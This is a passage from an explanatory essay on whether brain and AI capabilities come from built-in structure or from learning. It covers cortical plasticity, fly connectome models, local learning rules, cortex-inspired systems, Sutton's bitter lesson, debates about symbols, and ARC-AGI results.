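Cannell cites these ferrets as key evidence that the cortex is general-purpose, along with blind people who navigate by echoes and process them partly in the visual cortex. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) concludes more narrowly that the ferrets' auditory cortex may have performed its usual kind of computation on a new input without taking on a new function. The ferrets only had to detect a light, which doesn't require neurons tuned to angles.

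The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the auditory cortex contains circuits suited only to sound. It is compatible with a weaker idea, that the sensory areas share an inherited method of processing signals. The rewired cortex worked less well than normal visual cortex. Cannell suggests that the crude surgery may be the cause, but an inherited specialisation for sound would also explain it.

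### Face areas in infants

Although the cortex is so flexible, its specialised areas are in nearly the same places in everyone. One area on the underside of the brain responds mainly to faces, and people who lose this area have permanent trouble recognising faces. In 2022, Heather Kosakowski, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues reported that brain scans of infants aged two to nine months already showed separate areas responding most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes.

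Early appearance alone doesn't prove that these areas are innate. Byrnes calculates that a three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds. Newborns do prefer simple face-like patterns, but a crude detector outside the cortex could be responsible. Some classic findings about newborns are also in doubt. For instance, babies seem to imitate adults who stick out their tongues, but they also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music.

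Experiments that prevent animals from seeing faces should be more decisive, but their results conflict. Zador cites evidence that monkeys that had never seen a face still preferred faces when first shown them. In 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces showed no such preference. These monkeys also had no face areas in their brains, although their areas for other categories developed normally.

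Arcaro and colleagues think an inherited map of the visual field can explain why face areas are always in the same place. Monkeys normally look straight at faces, so faces keep activating the part of the map that represents the centre of gaze. Defenders of innate circuits can reply that the face areas might have formed and then disappeared from lack of use. The experiment does not rule this out, but it shows that a mature face area requires experience.

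### Activity before the eyes open

Some of the brain's organisation exists before any experience of the outside world. According to *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, gradients of signalling molecules first divide the cortex into regions, and neural activity then partly directs how finer structures form within them. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that neurons in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles even in animals that have never opened their eyes. This is a serious objection to the claim that the cortex's initial output is useless.

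Byrnes replies that learning can begin before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open, and he suggests that they serve as artificial training data. In 2021, Xinxin Ge, Michael Crair and colleagues found that in young mice, these waves move in the same direction as the image of the world does when a mouse runs forward. When the researchers disrupted this pattern, neurons further along the visual pathway became worse at detecting the direction of motion.

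This reply saves the theory but makes it harder to test. If the genome can generate the training data, it can determine which circuit learning produces, so that circuit is both learned and innate. The commenter makes a similar point by asking when the brain counts as "initialised", since neurons form, connect and adjust their connections at overlapping times. If the cortex trains on retinal waves, that still counts against an inherited list of connections, but it brings Byrnes's view closer to the first view.

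### Fly circuits with measured wiring

In fruit flies, researchers can measure the wiring itself. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues built a network with the measured connections between 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system. The wiring map doesn't show how strongly or how quickly the neurons respond, so the team set these properties by training the model to detect motion in videos. All neurons of a type shared the same values, much as a convolutional network repeats its filters, so the model had only 734 adjustable numbers for about 1.5 million connections.

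The researchers did not fit the model to recordings from flies, yet its predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 earlier studies. The known wiring and the task were enough to work out much of what the individual neurons do. Training here stands in mainly for evolution, since a fly doesn't need millions of examples to detect motion. In another 2024 model, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons of the fly brain without training it on a task. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons also activated the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts.

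Both models support the view that evolution can build specialised circuits in detail. Cannell accepts this for very small brains, where the genome can specify individual connections, but argues that larger brains need more general rules. A fly brain has far more than the 1,000 neurons Cannell has in mind, but is still tiny compared with a human cortex.

The fly's centre for learning, the mushroom body, is wired very differently. Byrnes notes that some of its connections differ even between genetically identical flies, so the genome cannot have assigned each of them a specific meaning. About 20 kinds of dopamine neuron send teaching signals to its different compartments. The third view would predict this combination of fixed circuits for vision and taste, partly random connections for learning, and several separate teaching signals. It is less clear that the human cortex resembles the mushroom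 body. The commenter on Byrnes's essay objects that connections between cortical layers are not random, at least in mature animals, and that neighbouring cortical neurons receive similar signals, which evolution could use to prepare a circuit in advance.

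## Learning from signals available at a single synapse

If experience shapes much of the cortex, some process must determine which connections strengthen and which weaken. Backpropagation does this in artificial networks, but brains probably cannot run it in its usual form. Researchers have therefore looked for learning rules that use only the signals available at a single connection. Most rules that perform well on large tasks still depend on some information from elsewhere.

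### Why backpropagation is hard to find in a brain

Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to BᵢOⱼ, the receiving cell's error times the sending cell's activity. It calculates the error from the errors in the next layer:

Bᵢ = f′(zᵢ) Σₖ wₖᵢ Bₖ,

where zᵢ is the cell's total input, f′ is the slope of its activation function, and wₖᵢ is the weight from cell i to cell k in the next layer. Suppose the slope is 1, and cell i connects to two cells with weights 2 and −1. If their errors are 0.3 and 0.1, the error of cell i is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

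The weights 2 and −1 belong to connections that carry signals forward. Synapses transmit in one direction, so the errors would have to return through other connections with exactly the same strengths. This requirement is called the *weight transport problem*.

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of learning rules, lists further obstacles. Each cell needs its own precise error. The backward pass cannot begin until the forward pass is complete, and the network must retain every cell's activity until the error arrives. Real neurons also communicate in spikes, which, like other yes-or-no outputs, have no useful derivative.

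Another problem is that a single neuron cannot transmit an error that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, as *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (Abel and Ullman, 2026) explains. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and according to *Dale's law*, it either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them.

These obstacles prevent the brain from using backpropagation exactly, but it may still compute something similar. Abel and Ullman cite 2026 experiments in which Francioni and colleagues found feedback signals in dendrites (the input branches of neurons) that contributed to learning in opposite directions.

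### Hebbian and three-factor rules

Hebb's rule, Δw = ηOᵢOⱼ, is strictly local, with the constant η setting the size of the change. In its simplest form the rule is unstable, because a stronger connection makes the receiving cell more active, which strengthens the connection further. Variants such as Oja's rule add a decay term that keeps the weights bounded. A deeper limitation is that the rule uses no information about success, so a Hebbian network, like the neocognitron, learns patterns that are common in its input, whether or not they are useful.

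Biologists have measured a related rule in real neurons, called *spike-timing-dependent plasticity* (STDP). A synapse grows stronger if the sending cell fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weaker if the order is reversed. In 2015, Peter Diehl and Matthew Cook used STDP to train a spiking network with 6,400 excitatory neurons, which then recognised 95% of handwritten digits. They used the digits' labels only after training, to find out which digit each neuron responded to.

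A *three-factor rule* adds information about success:

Δw = η · M · e.

M is a signal broadcast to many synapses, such as a release of dopamine, which the brain's innate reward circuits could control. The *eligibility trace* e is a fading record, kept at the synapse, of recent joint activity in the two cells it connects.

Suppose an animal presses a lever and gets food two seconds later. At one synapse, both cells were active during the press, which set the trace to 1. The trace halves every second, so it is 0.25 when the food arrives. The animal expected a reward of 0.2 and received 1, so M = 0.8. With η = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.02. If no food had come, M would have been −0.2 and the weight would have fallen by 0.005. A synapse whose sending cell was silent has a trace of 0 and does not change in either case.

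Only the trace is strictly local, but M is a single number that a chemical could plausibly carry. The disadvantage is that M reinforces every recently active synapse alike, including those that had nothing to do with the lever. These irrelevant changes cancel out only over many trials, and more slowly in larger networks. Al Mubasher and Awad say the main drawback of such rules is that they don't assign credit through many layers.

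*E-prop* (2020) combines local traces with a separate learning signal for each neuron. Guillaume Bellec and colleagues used it to train spiking networks to recognise speech sounds and play two Atari games. E-prop came closer to backpropagation's performance than earlier rules of this type, but did not match it.

Geoffrey Hinton's *forward-forward* method (2022) can also be written as a three-factor rule. Each layer calculates its "goodness", the sum of its squared activities. Training raises the goodness for real examples and lowers it for false ones, such as an image with the wrong label. With the usual activation function, each weight changes in proportion to OᵢOⱼ times a factor that depends on the whole layer's goodness. The layer therefore has to broadcast one number to its synapses, but no error passes between layers.

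### Sending errors by other routes

*Feedback alignment* keeps the backward pass but sends errors through fixed random connections. In the earlier example, return weights of 0.5 and 1 would give cell i an error of 0.5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.25, which has the right sign but the wrong size. Return weights of −1 and 0.5 would give −0.25, which also has the wrong sign.

Feedback alignment can work because, over many steps, the forward weights come to resemble the return weights, which makes the errors more accurate. This happens because the returned errors influence how active the cells in a hidden layer become, and the forward weights above them change in proportion to that activity. The method solves the weight transport problem, but each cell still receives its own error in a separate phase. A direct version sends the output error to all hidden layers at once, so the error doesn't have to pass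 through them one at a time.

Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusing Blame*, tested a simpler scheme called Error Diffusion, in which each hidden cell receives the error of only one output. In a digit recogniser, for example, some cells would receive only the error for "3". The network also obeys Dale's law. It recognised 96.7% of handwritten digits, compared with 97.6% for direct feedback alignment without this constraint. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the gap was larger, at 61.7% against 69.1%. Error Diffusion did better than backpropagation at making a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run, but worse on Craftax, an exploration game.

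*Predictive coding* replaces the backward pass with a period of settling. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and error cells represent the difference between the prediction and the actual activity. The activities shift to reduce the total squared error, and then each weight changes in proportion to the product of the error at one end and the activity at the other.

In a chain of three cells, suppose the input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 1. The middle cell starts at 0.5 and predicts an output of 0.5, but the correct output is 1. With the output held at 1, the middle cell settles at 0.75, halfway between the 0.5 predicted from the input and the 1 needed to produce the correct output. This leaves an error of 0.25 at both the middle cell and the output cell. With a learning rate of η, the first weight then changes by η × 0.25 × 1 = 0.25η and the second by η × 0.25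 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19η. Backpropagation would change them in the same direction but by different amounts, 0.5η and 0.25η. Under certain assumptions, the two methods give the same changes.

Predictive coding changes each weight using only signals available at that synapse, but errors still travel between neighbouring layers while the network settles. It also requires error cells connected to the right neurons.

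Abel and Ullman address the problem of signs by using two feedback channels that never go negative. One channel strengthens connections and the other weakens them:

Δw = ηOⱼ(B⁺ − B⁻).

They prove that this gives exactly the same changes as backpropagation if the forward and feedback weights match at the start. Both sets of weights then receive equal changes, so they keep matching. The rule is local, but the model includes no process that would make the weights match in the first place.

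### How far the rules scale

Al Mubasher and Awad collected the strongest published results for each family of rules. ImageNet is a much harder test than digits or CIFAR-10.

| Rule | Signal from outside the synapse | Strong published result |
|---|---|---|
| STDP | None | 95% on handwritten digits |
| Forward-forward | One number per layer | 26.21% on ImageNet |
| Predictive coding | Errors from neighbouring layers | Close to backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet, with about 15 layers |
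| Feedback alignment | Errors through random connections | About a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet |
| Product feedback alignment | Errors through several return connections | 69.30% on ImageNet (backpropagation: 69.69%) |
| Weight Mirror | Errors through learned return connections | 76.6% on ImageNet (backpropagation: 77.1%) |

The baseline for the forward-forward result is 76.21%, from a ResNet-50 trained with backpropagation. The baseline comes from a different study and network, so the exact size of the gap, 50 percentage points, means little, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The last two comparisons are better controlled because each trained the same type of network with both methods. Weight Mirror learns its return weights with a local rule, but then uses them to send every cell an error.

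Spikes do not seem to be the main obstacle. The spiking network QKFormer reached 85.65% accuracy on ImageNet when trained using backpropagation with a smooth substitute for the missing derivative of a spike.

Al Mubasher and Awad conclude that rules which send errors through the network, or closely approximate backpropagation, scale much better than strictly local ones. They say their conclusion would change if a rule that sends no error signal back through the network, even through random connections, matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet or in a GPT-type language model, with comparable training compute. They found no such result.

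This is a fair test of engineering performance but a weaker guide to how brains learn, since brains don't learn from a million labelled photographs. Hardware also favours backpropagation, because graphics processors are built for large matrix multiplications and handle sparse, independent updates inefficiently. Local rules might do better on other hardware, but work on chips with built-in plasticity has not yet produced a rule that scales.

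### Machines built from a repeated cortical circuit

The uniform structure of the cortex suggests another approach, which is to design one circuit, give it a simple learning rule and copy it many times.

Numenta, a company that Jeff Hawkins co-founded in 2005, developed *hierarchical temporal memory* to learn sequences. A typical version has 2,048 columns of 32 cells, and each input activates about 40 columns. It works as follows:

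1. A cell becomes "predictive" if one of its dendrites receives signals from enough recently active cells.
2. The next input activates its columns. In each active column, only the predictive cells fire. If there are none, all 32 cells fire, which marks the input as unexpected.
3. Each potential connection has a number called its permanence, and it transmits signals only if this number is above a threshold. After a correct prediction, permanence rises for connections from cells that were active and falls for the others on the same dendrite.

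Suppose the system learns the sequences ABCD and XBCY. The letter C activates the same columns in both, but different cells within them, so the system can predict D after ABC and Y after XBC. The designers fixed the layout, the thresholds and the learning rule, and the system learned the connections. This learning is strictly local, although Al Mubasher and Awad point out that the permanence rule is an abstraction, not a mechanism anyone has measured in a synapse.

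Numenta's researchers found that the system predicted demand for New York taxis about as well as a conventional recurrent network, and adapted quickly when the pattern changed. On Numenta's own benchmark for detecting anomalies in data streams, it scored about 70 out of 100, among the best results at the time. But in 2021, Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh criticised this benchmark and several others for mislabelled data. The system never had comparable success on large tasks, and Numenta later worked on making conventional networks more efficient.

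Hawkins and colleagues also proposed the Thousand Brains theory, in which each cortical column learns models of whole objects and the columns vote on what they are sensing. Monty, the first working system based on the theory, consists of copies of one learning module. The designers specified the module, its message format and the voting procedure. Each module learns three-dimensional maps of objects by recording which features it senses at which locations. If one sensor is on the handle of a mug and another is on the rim, the input from each may fit several objects, but voting can leave the mug as the only candidate.

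The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta, develops Monty as open-source software and describes it as being at an early stage. In 2025, Monty's developers tested how well it could recognise a standard set of simulated household objects and determine their orientation. They reported that it learned new objects quickly, without forgetting old ones, and with much less computation than common deep networks. They call its learning "Hebbian-like", but Monty stores its maps as explicit data and does not simulate synapses.

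The company Vicarious, whose co-founder Dileep George had also co-founded Numenta, built the *recursive cortical network*. Like the neocognitron, it alternates feature-detecting layers with layers that tolerate small shifts. Sideways connections keep neighbouring pieces of an outline aligned, and the network represents outlines separately from surfaces. This structure is fixed, but the network learns which pieces of outline make up each character and how they connect. To read an image, it proposes characters from the bottom up, then works back down to find the combination that best explains the image, including where letters overlap.

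In 2017, George and colleagues tested the network on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated programs. It solved 66.6% of those from Google's reCAPTCHA, 64.4% from BotDetect, 57.4% from Yahoo and 57.1% from PayPal. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve 1% of them. The network needed only a few clean examples of each character. George and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on 2.3 million images. It reached about 90% accuracy on reCAPTCHA, but this fell to 38% when they increased the spacing between letters by 15%.

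This is good evidence that the right built-in structure can greatly reduce the training data needed. However, the designers chose that structure to suit outlined shapes, and it did not replace convolutional networks for photographs. Google shut down its text-based reCAPTCHA in 2018. Vicarious concentrated on industrial robots until Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought it in 2022.

### Whether wiring or training makes a network resemble visual cortex

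A rule that trains a poor image classifier could still be a good model of the brain. Researchers can test this by comparing how networks and brains respond to the same images. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained a small convolutional network with four learning rules and left another copy untrained. The brain data came from three people who had viewed 720 photographs in a scanner.

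For every pair of photographs, Leutenegger measured how much the network's responses to the two photographs differed, and did the same for the brain's responses, then correlated the two sets of differences. The table gives these correlations for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and LOC, a later area that responds to objects.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | V1 | LOC |
|---|---|---|---|
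| None | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 |

The untrained network seems to resemble V1 more than any trained one does, though Leutenegger has since added a notice that this main result depends on how the data are analysed. There were other reasons to doubt it. The untrained network's lead over backpropagation disappeared when the comparison used images 32 pixels wide, the size the networks had trained on, instead of 224. Each photograph's brightness, a single number, also scored 0.054, as much as the untrained network.

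The follow-up, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026), compared 28 variants of the analysis on the same data. The untrained network was clearly ahead of the one trained with backpropagation in 5 variants and clearly behind in 9, and the other 14 were inconclusive. Its lead depends largely on whether the analysis removes a pattern of activity common to all photographs. If this pattern remains, the comparison mostly reflects how strongly V1 responds to each image, which depends on contrast.

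Leutenegger also used a different method, predicting brain activity from a fitted combination of a network's features. With this method, the network trained with backpropagation predicted brain activity better than the untrained network and those trained with the other three rules. It also did better than the untrained network for all eight people in a second dataset. But simple measurements of brightness and contrast predicted V1 activity better than any of the networks, so the experiment is weak evidence about which learning rule the brain uses.

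Other studies also suggest that part of the resemblance comes from wiring. In 2025, Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner reported that untrained convolutional networks predict activity in visual cortex well if they have enough channels. Kuhn et al. (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, searched for architectures that resemble the brain even with random weights, and found some that scored higher than trained image classifiers. However, the search adapts the wiring to the brain, so these networks still involve some learning.

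Training seems to matter more in later visual areas. *Brain hierarchy score* compared trained and untrained versions of 29 networks and found that the order of a network's layers matched the order of the brain's visual areas better after training. The difference was largest in the higher layers. *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* found that networks with random weights matched neurons in V2, the area after V1, less well than trained networks did.

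The strongest evidence on how errors need to travel comes from Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*. They divided a convolutional network into three stages, corresponding to the visual areas V1, V2 and V4. Each stage had its own objective, and no error passed between stages. Each had to respond similarly to all frames of a short artificial video but differently to different videos, with later stages doing this over larger areas and longer periods.

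Yerxa and colleagues compared the network with recordings from 416 neurons in macaque monkeys. It predicted the neurons' responses in all three areas better than a network of similar design trained end to end to classify images. When the researchers let errors pass between stages, the predictions became slightly worse. In V1, however, a network with ordinary classification training did only modestly better than one with random weights, and hand-designed filters did better than all the trained networks.

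Yerxa and colleagues also found a reason why untrained networks can score so well. The usual method predicts each neuron from many network units, and a flexible enough combination of random features can fit many things. When they allowed only a few units per neuron, the trained networks generally had a larger lead. In V1, the random network came close to the classifier only when it could use hundreds of units.

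The three-stage network therefore supports learning that is local to a brain area. It doesn't show that learning can be local to a synapse, because backpropagation still calculates the weight changes within each stage.

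## How built-in structure trades against data and computation

KBANN's rules, DeepProbLog's definition of addition and the layout of convolutional networks all helped most when training examples were scarce. A standard statistical calculation shows why, and why this advantage can become a handicap as the amount of data grows.

### The cost of wrong structure and the cost of flexibility

Suppose a model predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of its inputs and learns the weights from n noisy examples. The noise makes every learned weight slightly wrong. If the inputs are independent and have a variance of 1, each weight adds about s²/n to the model's squared error, where s² is the variance of the noise. (The average of n noisy measurements has the same variance, s²/n.) A model with d weights therefore has an *excess error* of about s²d/n, on top of the noise that no model can predict.

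Now suppose there are 1,000 inputs, and a designer believes that only 10 of them matter. The structured model learns d₁ = 10 weights and ignores the other inputs, while a flexible model learns all d₂ = 1,000. Their excess errors are about

structured: b² + s²d₁/n

flexible: s²d₂/n,

where b² is the error that would remain even with unlimited data because the designer was wrong. If the ignored inputs really have no effect, b is 0. The two errors are equal when

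n = s²(d₂ − d₁)/b².

With s² = 1 and b² = 0.01, this gives 990/0.01 = 99,000 examples. The flexible model does better only with more examples than that.

| Examples | Flexible | Structured, b² = 0.01 | Structured, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 99,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01001 | 0.00001 |

The designer's mistake in this example is small. If each of the 990 ignored inputs has a true weight of only about 0.003, b² is 0.01. A b² ten times smaller would move the crossing point to 990,000 examples.

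If b = 0, the flexible model always has the larger error, because d₂/n is larger than d₁/n for every n. It needs 100 times as many examples to reach the same error. But the gap between the two errors shrinks from 0.099 with 10,000 examples to 0.00099 with a million. Correct structure can therefore become unnecessary without ever doing harm, and equal performance on a huge dataset doesn't show that the structure was wrong.

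### What the calculation leaves out

The formula s²d/n works only if there are many more examples than weights. With fewer examples than weights, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, and the formula does not predict which one training will find. Large networks often have more weights than examples, as the largest vision transformer in the 2020 comparison did.

Such networks can work because training tends to reach some of the settings that fit the data rather than others. In linear regression, gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Researchers understand this tendency less well in large networks, but it also acts as an inductive bias, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of a network's flexibility. Earlier training on other data also changes which settings the network tends to reach, which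 is why a pre-trained network can learn a new task from a few examples.

The calculation also assumes that training finds the best weights, however much computation that takes. Structure can greatly reduce this computation, as shared filters do, or greatly increase it, as exact inference in logic programs can. Sometimes computation also produces the data. AlphaZero trained on games it played against itself, so more computation gave it more examples.

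Finally, the calculation assumes that the test examples resemble the training examples. When they don't, more data of the same kind may not help a flexible model at all.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that AI researchers usually work as if the available computing power were constant, which leaves them little choice but to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first and is satisfying, but the gains level off. Meanwhile, computing keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, a general method that can use the extra computing power overtakes the knowledge-based one.

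Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. He concludes that designers should build in only methods for discovering knowledge and leave out their own ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, because the world is too complicated for simple descriptions. In terms of the calculation, n keeps growing and b² doesn't shrink, so the flexible model eventually does better.

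His evidence comes from the history of four fields. In chess, massive search defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. But the winning machine, IBM's Deep Blue, also contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. Its evaluation recognised about 8,000 features of a position, and its engineers set most of their weights by hand. Sutton notes that learning played little part in Deep Blue. In Go, search combined with self-play did make most human knowledge of the game unnecessary. People still wrote the tree search, but this doesn't contradict Sutton, because he counts search as a general method.

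Speech recognition changed in the direction Sutton describes, toward less built-in structure. Hidden Markov models beat hand-written rules about sounds and words because they were more general and learned from data. Decades later, end-to-end networks, which had less prescribed structure, displaced hidden Markov models. A researcher who skipped those models in 1985 and trained one large network would probably have failed for lack of data and computing power. The best amount of structure seems to have fallen gradually, but it was well above zero at each stage.

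Vision is the most awkward case for the lesson. Sutton writes that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". But convolution builds in a symmetry between positions, and he lists symmetries among the things to leave out. In the same month, Rodney Brooks, who designed the layered robots, objected that people had designed convolutional networks to handle shifted images. People also designed the attention mechanism in transformers, though it assumes less about the input. Vision transformers have since done without convolution, as the lesson would predict, but convolutional networks matched them when both used similar amounts of computation. The b² of convolution therefore appears to be very small.

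The history supports a narrower lesson than Sutton's. Detailed knowledge of a subject, such as rules of good chess play or descriptions of speech sounds, has tended to lose to learning as computing grew, but broad structure that matches the problem has often survived. Sutton's four fields also don't include any with known governing equations, such as weather. Fully learned weather models have matched NeuralGCM at short forecasts, but several responded implausibly to warmer oceans.

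### Marcus's case for hybrids

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) replied that Sutton's examples all come from closed-ended domains such as games, object classification and speech recognition. Common sense is open-ended, and Marcus expected computing power alone to give only patchy results there. His evidence came from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Given a prompt about clothes left at the dry cleaner's and not picked up, it generated "at my mom's house" as their location. Given a prompt in which two of six frogs left a log and three joined, it generated a total of seventeen instead of seven.

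His alternative has four parts:

- a hybrid architecture that combines learning with operations on symbols
- a large store of knowledge, some of it abstract and causal
- reasoning procedures that can use this knowledge
- *cognitive models*, which keep track of the people and objects in a situation, their properties and how they are related

In the frog example, a cognitive model would record six frogs, subtract two and add three. Marcus predicted that systems without something like this would "forever resemble GPT-2".

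He also gives a small example of why data may not be enough. A network receives four-digit binary numbers and has to return each one unchanged. If all its training examples are even numbers, the last digit is always 0. The network then handles new even numbers correctly, but typically turns 1111 into 1110. People immediately prefer the rule "copy the number", although "copy three digits and write 0" fits the examples equally well. The network fails because the connections to its last output have only learned to produce 0, and nothing in the design connects that output with the other three. Training on more even numbers would only reinforce the error. A designer could fix this by applying one learned function to every digit, as a convolutional network does with the positions in an image.

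Marcus's prediction did not hold up. Current language models easily answer questions about dry cleaning and frogs, and they gained this ability mainly through more data and computation, without a hand-built store of common sense. Programs around the models often do exact calculations and searches, which is closer to what he proposed, but the models no longer need them for examples this simple.

This counts against the idea that designers have to provide the machinery for structured models of the world. An intelligent system might still need such models, but a network could form them during training.

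### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument for combinable symbols

Marcus's view has a famous precedent. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain thought unless they implemented a system of symbols. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Abilities to think come in related groups. Anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats.
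2. Symbols explain this. If a thought consists of reusable parts in definite positions, someone who can form one of these thoughts has everything needed to form the other.
3. A network has no such guarantee, because engineers could train one to handle the first sentence but not the second.
4. A network whose abilities always come in related groups must therefore implement a symbol system, and the symbols then do the explaining.

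The step from the third point to the fourth is the most doubtful, because the right training might get a network to recombine what it has learned even if its design doesn't guarantee that it can.

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this possibility with *meta-learning*, which trains a system on many small learning tasks so that it becomes better at learning. Each task was an artificial language in which invented words stood for coloured circles or for operations such as repeating something three times. A standard transformer was given example phrases with their meanings, then had to interpret new combinations of the words. The network had to learn to infer meanings from the examples and combine them, because the words changed meaning from task to task and memorising them did not help. On a new language, people answered about 80% of the questions correctly, and the network did about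 as well.

This is good evidence against the claim that systematic behaviour requires built-in symbols. But Lake and Baroni wrote the rules that generated the practice languages, so they built structure into the training tasks instead of into the network. On other tests, the network still failed when outputs were longer or sentence structures more complex than those it had practised.

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to current AI systems. People's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly used to be among the strongest evidence that minds are symbolic. They argue that modern networks have similar abilities, and that these abilities are therefore weaker evidence for symbolic minds.

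### Symbolic structure that networks learn by themselves

Similar behaviour doesn't reveal what happens inside a network. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, August 2026) examines how trained networks capture order in the vectors that represent their input. If a network simply added one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum.

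Their hypothesis was that networks use something close to a *tensor product representation*, which Paul Smolensky, one of the team, had proposed in the 1980s. It multiplies each item (the *filler*) by a vector for its position (the *role*) and then adds up the products. Suppose "cats" has the value 1 and "dogs" the value 3, the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes

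1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3),

and "dogs chase cats" becomes (3, 1). The general formula is

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + c,

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for a filler and its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. W and c stretch, rotate and shift the result, so the structure may be invisible to someone who looks at the raw numbers.

To test the hypothesis, McCoy and colleagues first proposed a set of roles, such as a letter's position counted from both ends of a list. They then fitted the vectors, W and c so that the formula reproduced the network's own vectors as closely as possible. Finally, they replaced the network's vectors with the formula's and checked whether the network still gave the right answers.

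The replacement almost always worked for small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. Across four types of network and these three tasks, average accuracy after the replacement was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3% in the other. A formula that ignored the order of the letters failed.

The largest test ran OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-20b on arithmetic, logic, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. The formula replaced the vectors for the variable part of the input in every layer. On each task, the model's average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its normal accuracy.

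McCoy and colleagues could also edit single parts of a representation. For example, they took the model's vectors for −2 + 3 × −4, subtracted the contribution of the 3 and added that of an 8. This should change the model's answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved an adjective from one noun to another, or a letter between two lists. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

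McCoy and colleagues tested whether the networks combine separate parts or use an unrelated vector for each pair of filler and role. They left certain pairs out when they fitted the formula, such as the letter C in third place. The formula still worked for the missing pairs in most networks, though not for gpt-oss-20b's arithmetic.

These results are limited because people had to propose the roles, choosing task-specific ones for gpt-oss-20b, and because the inputs followed simple templates. The network still had to produce the answer from the substituted vectors, so the study explains more about how the network represents a problem than about how it solves one.

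The study suggests that designers don't have to build in symbols for a network to use them. Built-in symbols may still be useful, though, because the learned versions are imprecise. In another experiment, a decoder reconstructed sentences from the vector that gpt-oss-20b formed at the full stop. It got 71% of complicated sentences exactly right from the model's own vectors, but 96% from the cleaner versions produced by the formula. McCoy and colleagues therefore think that networks approximate symbol systems, and that some of the deviations may be useful, for example in handling the less rule-like parts of language. They reject both the view that networks make symbols superfluous and Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that networks must implement symbols exactly.

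Learned symbols need data. Language models receive vastly more text than a child hears, and the people who wrote that text were already using grammar and logic. Networks also often fail on new combinations. For example, a network that has seen "hedgehog" only as a subject may make mistakes when the word appears as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may form orderly representations only for combinations that occurred in training. A hand-written rule about subjects and objects would cover the new case immediately.

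### AlexNot and the ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began in 2019, seem designed to favour built-in structure. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so designers can't program the rules in advance, but the rules all use basic ideas such as movement, counting and sameness. When the harder second version appeared in March 2025, plain language models scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2025).

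In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tried these puzzles with AlexNot, a program with no neural network. AlexNot uses evolutionary search to find a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It repeatedly varies the candidate programs and favours those that are simple and make few errors. Hand-written detectors for the basic ideas guide the search.

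AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the equivalent of 16 out of 120. It used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. Case and Danger call this score on par with the top three entries in the 2025 contest. This is generous, since *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives those scores as 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. The contest entries also faced private puzzles, whereas anyone can study the public ones while designing a program.

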